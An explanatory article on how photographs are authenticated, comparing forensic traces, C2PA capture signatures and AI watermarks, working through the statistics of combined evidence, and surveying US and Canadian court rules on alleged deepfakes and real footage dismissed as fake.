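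If someone photographs two people acting out a bribe in a car park, every lens trace, noise pattern and shadow is genuine, the depth is correct and the signature is valid. Sony states in a footnote to its *Camera Authenticity Solution* page that its service doesn't verify whether what a photo is claimed to show is true. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) makes the same point about Apple's system.

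The problem is older than digital cameras. In 1917 two cousins in the English village of Cottingley began photographing each other with paper cutouts of fairies. A photographic expert later examined the negatives and correctly declared them genuine single exposures. Many people believed the fairies were real, and the cousins did not admit to using cutouts until the 1980s.

A depth check would probably have flagged the paper fairies. It limits forgers to scenes they can physically build or act out. They could still stage the bribe in the car park, but a meeting between two heads of state would take convincing doubles and a bombed city would take a film set, whereas a generator can produce either picture in seconds.

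## Forensic traces and signatures compared

A staged scene photographed with a camera that signs its images passes both camera-trace analysis and signature checks. Most other fakes pass only one of these tests, or pass each for a different reason.

| | Traces in the picture | Capture signature |
|---|---|---|
| Claim it supports | A camera, or one particular sensor, probably recorded these pixels | Somebody with access to a certified key signed exactly these data |
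| Whom the viewer must trust | The examiner and the people who collected the test pictures | The camera maker, the certificate authority, the timestamp service and the maker of the validator |
| How errors arise | Chance, shared phone software, compression, good simulation | Stolen keys, hacked phones, photographed screens, lax validators |
| Can anyone measure the error rate? | Yes, but it changes with new phones and new fakes | Only for honest use, not for attacks |
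| What a forger needs | Software for class traces, and the camera or its pictures for a sensor fingerprint | A key, control of a signing phone, or a good screen |
| Old or unsigned pictures | Works | Doesn't work |
| After resizing and upload | Scene geometry survives, the sensor fingerprint partly, most processing traces rarely | The signature fails or disappears |
| Risk to photographers | The fingerprint can link an anonymous picture to a phone | A reused key links pictures, a single-use key doesn't |

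A laboratory can take 1,000 photographs with known phones, run a camera fingerprint test on them and count the mistakes. The count may be out of date within a year, but an opposing expert can check it. The mathematics behind a signature has practically no chance of failing, so the real error rate for signatures depends on how many people control a hacked signing phone, which nobody knows. Signing and verifying 10,000 genuine photographs in a laboratory would not measure that number, even if the test produced no mistakes.

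Signature failures are easier to repair than failures of forensic traces. A manufacturer that learns a phone has been hacked can revoke the phone's certificates and fix the flaw, but nobody can withdraw a published program that imitates demosaicing.

Either side in a dispute can hire an examiner to repeat a forensic measurement. Anyone can also repeat a signature check, but the validators that Golaszewski and colleagues tested sometimes gave conflicting results, even on whether a picture was AI-generated.

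An archive can now sign a photograph taken in 1990, but the signature protects the file only from the time of signing, and the archive has to vouch for its earlier history. If nobody signed a picture when it was new, an examiner has only forensic traces and outside evidence to go on.

### Who signs, keeps and shows credentials in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a count of signed photographs, but few devices can make them. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) lists the Google Pixel 10, Nikon Z6 III, Leica M11-P, and Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II among recent releases that support C2PA. According to Stout, Sony's paid verification service works with some Alpha and Cinema Line cameras, but only for still images, not video. Apple's optional system works on two iPhone models.

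Many pictures then lose their records on the way to the viewer. In February 2026, Young and colleagues made a picture with Microsoft's image generator, which attached a C2PA record, and posted it on five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the record automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the uploader opted into one, which a forger would not do. The test used one generated picture, so it doesn't show how the platforms treat signed photographs. YouTube must read some records automatically, since Buchanan's forged video received a camera label there.

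Labels on generated pictures are patchy too. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels.

California law will increase coverage. From January 2027, large platforms must detect, keep and show provenance data that meet a recognised standard, as far as is technically feasible. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones for sale in the state must let users add such data. Young and colleagues warn that the law's wording may also lead platforms to display ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.

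### What a missing signature is worth

If s is the share of genuine pictures that reach the viewer with a valid signature, and f is the share of fakes that do, then a missing signature favours "fake" by

(1 − f) / (1 − s)

With f at the earlier invented figure of 1 in 10,000, the result depends almost entirely on s.

| Genuine pictures that arrive signed | A missing signature favours "fake" by |
|---|---|
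| 1% | 1.01 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The share of genuine pictures that arrive signed today is unknown but probably near the top of the table, where a missing signature is almost no evidence. More signing cameras would not change this on their own. If 90% of genuine pictures started out signed and platforms removed 80% of those signatures, only 18% would arrive signed, and the ratio would be about 1.2.

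How much a missing signature matters depends on the share of photographs from the claimed source that are signed. The Pixel 10's camera app signs every photograph, so a missing signature is strong evidence against a claim that a JPEG came from it unaltered. It is no evidence against the same claim about a six-year-old phone, which would not have signed the photograph.

The same difference will matter more as coverage grows. Suppose 90% of genuine pictures worldwide arrive signed, but only 10% of those from a war zone do. A viewer who applies the worldwide ratio of 10 to an unsigned war photograph overstates the evidence against it about ninefold, because the correct ratio is 1.1. Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of pictures without credentials as credentials spread, and point out that people who record human-rights abuses may have no signing device.

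### Linking signatures, watermarks and soft hashes

Young and colleagues studied what happens when a company protects a picture in three ways at once. The company attaches a signed C2PA record, embeds an invisible watermark containing a reference number for the record, and stores a soft hash of the picture. A soft hash is a short code computed from a coarse version of the image, so small edits barely change it. Young and colleagues call this hash a fingerprint, but it is unrelated to the sensor fingerprint. Databases link the watermark number and the soft hash to a stored copy of the record.

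The researchers listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various attacks and errors. They considered only 20 good enough for high confidence that the file is the one the company signed. In 16 of those, the file still has its record and the hash matches. In the other four, the record is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the picture.

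The watermark therefore helps when a website strips the record but leaves the pixels unchanged. If the site also shrinks the picture, the stored hash no longer matches and the result drops to low confidence. Young and colleagues suggest showing the public only high-confidence results and giving the rest to forensic investigators. That policy would avoid many misleading labels but leave most pictures on social media with no result.

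According to the study, even all three methods together don't resist deliberate removal. The study also assumes, for all 60 combinations, that a company generates and signs the picture in its own data centre. It describes high confidence as unattainable for a conventional offline camera and recommends protected hardware inside the device.

### When a valid signature and a watermark disagree

In the Microsoft scheme, a checker that finds an intact record stops without checking the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues showed what such a checker can miss. They generated 500 pictures with SDXL and used Meta's open-source Pixel Seal to embed a 256-bit watermark in each. They then signed each picture in two ways. In one record, they stated that AI had created the picture. In the other, they stated only that somebody had edited it in a photo editor.

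The public Content Credentials Verify tool labeled one version of a test picture AI-generated and the other human-edited. Both signatures were valid, because C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose AI origin. The tool's only warning was about the certificate, which the researchers had issued themselves. A forger could get the same result without stealing a signing key, by lightly editing a generated picture in an ordinary program that supports C2PA.

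The researchers' remedy is to read the watermark as well and compare the answers:

| | No AI watermark | AI watermark |
|---|---|---|
| No valid record | Nothing to go on | Probably synthetic |
| Valid record that discloses AI | Synthetic, by the signer's account | Synthetic, and both agree |
| Valid record that doesn't mention AI | Compatible with a genuine photograph | Contradiction |

The detection program counted a watermark as present if it recovered at least 75% of the digits. An unmarked picture should match about 50%. If each digit is like a coin toss, fewer than one unmarked picture in a quadrillion would reach 75%. The watermark survived JPEG compression, cropping and a simulated screenshot, and the program sorted all 3,500 test files correctly.

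That perfect score comes from a test with one robust watermark and no real photographs. If a forger removes the watermark before signing, the file falls in the same cell of the table as an authentic photograph. Nemecek and colleagues consider this failure arguably more dangerous than the contradiction, because the joint check can't catch it either.

The contradiction doesn't always mean that the signer lied. Since Pixel Seal is open source, anyone can add its mark to a real photograph and then sign the result as an edit. A capture signature rules that out, because adding the mark afterwards would invalidate the signature. If a photograph has both a valid capture signature and an AI watermark, the mark was there when the camera signed. The most likely explanations are a photographed screen, a hacked phone, or AI processing inside the phone. Nemecek and colleagues simulated their screenshot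 digitally, so it is unclear how often a watermark would survive when a real camera photographs a television.

### One contested news picture, three ways

Suppose a news agency receives a picture of a burning fuel depot. The sender says it was taken that morning on a Pixel 10, and officials deny there was a fire.

If a photograph that appears to show a burning depot has a valid capture signature, and its lens fringes, noise and shadows are all consistent, the examiner may report that a key certified for the camera app signed the file and that nothing in the picture contradicts an ordinary photograph. A forger could still have hacked the phone, photographed a screen, or photographed a real fire somewhere else. A match with the phone's sensor fingerprint is evidence against a hacked phone, unless the forger could have copied the fingerprint. The match doesn't help exclude a photographed screen,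 for which the examiner needs depth data, a search for moiré, or other people's photographs of the smoke. The examiner may not report that the depot burned, because the photograph could show a different fire.

If the file has no signature but the same traces fit, the examiner should first ask for the original, because the phone would have signed it and a messaging app may have stripped the signature. Without the original, the examiner has only the traces, and their combined weight is easy to overstate.

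Suppose that fringes, brightness-dependent noise, a demosaicing pattern and consistent shadows each appear in 95% of genuine pictures and 10% of fakes (invented figures). Each trace is then 9.5 times as common in genuine pictures as in fakes. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 8,100 (9.5⁴), but this assumes that a fake with one trace is no more likely than other fakes to have the next. If the 10% were all made with the same physically based renderer, which produces all four traces together, then 10% of fakes have the whole set. About 81% of genuine pictures also have it (0.95⁴), so the correct ratio is about 8, roughly a thousandth of the multiplied figure.

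The general rule is

P(A and B | fake) = P(A | fake) × P(B | fake, A)

After finding trace A, the examiner has to consider how often fakes with A also have B. If one simulator produces both traces, fakes with A nearly always have B, so finding B adds little evidence. The simulator doesn't supply a sensor fingerprint, so a match is separate evidence against forgery by a stranger, though it is little evidence against forgery by the phone's owner. The examiner may therefore report that the unsigned picture is compatible with a photograph, and that the findings are evidence against a crude fake but only weak evidence against a careful one.

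If the signature is valid but the shadows of two tanks can't come from one sun, the examiner shouldn't automatically let either finding cancel the other. At the invented rates used earlier, a valid signature multiplies the odds of "genuine" by 2,000. If careful examiners find such a shadow error in 5% of genuine pictures and 50% of fakes, the error divides the odds by 10, which leaves a factor of 200. If they wrongly find one in only 0.1% of genuine pictures, and still in 50% of fakes, it divides the odds by 500, which leaves a factor of 4. Multiplying the two factors is reasonable here because a photographed screen keeps the shadows of the displayed picture, so signed fakes should fail the shadow test about as often as unsigned ones.

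The type of contradiction also helps the examiner decide what to check next. Impossible shadows suggest that the camera photographed a screen, that the phone was hacked, or that the examiner made a mistake, perhaps about a second light source such as the fire. Odd noise or a missing sensor fingerprint may come from the phone's own software. If the sun is too low for the stated hour, somebody may simply have replaced the timestamp. Until the examiner can support one explanation, they may report that the evidence conflicts, and the agency has good reason not to publish the photograph.

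### What courts ask

US federal courts set a low bar for authenticating a photograph. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness with knowledge of the photograph can be enough, so neither a forensic test nor a signature is required. The jury then decides whether to believe the evidence. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises an article arguing that this arrangement assumes, without stating it, that people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work.

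An examiner who testifies about sensor noise or shadows must satisfy Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires reliable methods reliably applied, so error rates measured on comparable pictures matter. A party could offer a validator's report with a written certificate under Rule 902(13), without a live witness. Furman's committee notes that the certificate establishes authenticity but not reliability, so the other side could still argue that the phone was hacked. Rule 901(b)(9) covers evidence from a process that "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a 2025 memo for the committee, which warned that abolishing this rule could make simple machine output harder to authenticate.

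The committee has drafted two further rules, neither of which is in force. Draft Rule 707 covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony. That would include a program's finding that a picture is AI-generated, though probably not the picture itself. The party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reached its result. Under the draft note, judges would also consider whether independent evaluators have access to the system. A published fingerprint test would do well on that point, unlike Apple's secret fraud model.

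Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who calls a picture an AI fabrication must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the picture must then show that it is more likely than not authentic, and a witness's word would no longer ordinarily be enough. Shadow lines that can't meet at a single point might satisfy the first requirement, and a valid capture signature could help greatly with the second. A missing signature should not satisfy the first while so few genuine pictures have one.

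The committee decided in May 2026 that courts didn't yet need a deepfake rule, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with the issue. In June, the committee above it sent Rule 707 back for more study, as Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* recounts. LCJ submitted *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* for an October symposium on whether either rule is necessary. That month OpenAI and Meta warned the rulemakers about deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* nevertheless describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

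Few reported cases could mean that fakes are rare or that most go unnoticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a federal court indicted someone over an event that never happened, based on fabricated audiovisual material from an informant. Nobody has established that AI made the material, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed it. The rulemakers heard of the case because a judge mentioned it in a survey response.

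### Genuine pictures dismissed as fake

People also profit when real footage is dismissed as fake. Gregory says that WITNESS began building its own verified-capture tools about fifteen years ago, after many claims that real footage from places such as Syria was false. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, reports that people once expected C2PA to expose fakes, but that its role is shifting towards proving that real footage is real, a problem Ukraine's public broadcaster has faced during the war.

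Young and colleagues describe how someone could cast doubt on a genuine photograph. The person opens it in an AI tool, makes a trivial edit such as filling in a patch of sky, and exports it. The tool accurately records that AI modified the picture, but a website that reduces this record to an "AI" label discredits the whole photograph. Showing the original and marking the edited region would defeat the trick. Alternatively, the person can use a generator to make a lookalike of the photograph, get a detector to flag the copy correctly, and present that result as if it applied to the original.

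The photographer's best defence against the second trick is the original file. An examiner can compare the two versions, check whether the original matches the phone, and verify its signature if it has one. A photographer who has kept only the copy on a social network can offer much less evidence.

Courts have some protection against unsupported claims of fakery. Furman's committee cites a 2019 appeal over a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages. The court upheld the exclusion of the demonstration because the defence had not connected it to the case. In another case, a court overturned a judgment for the defence after the defence lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis.

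Canadian judges received similar advice in 2026. The Canadian Judicial Council tells them not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, and not to dismiss one without considering it (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). Its guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.
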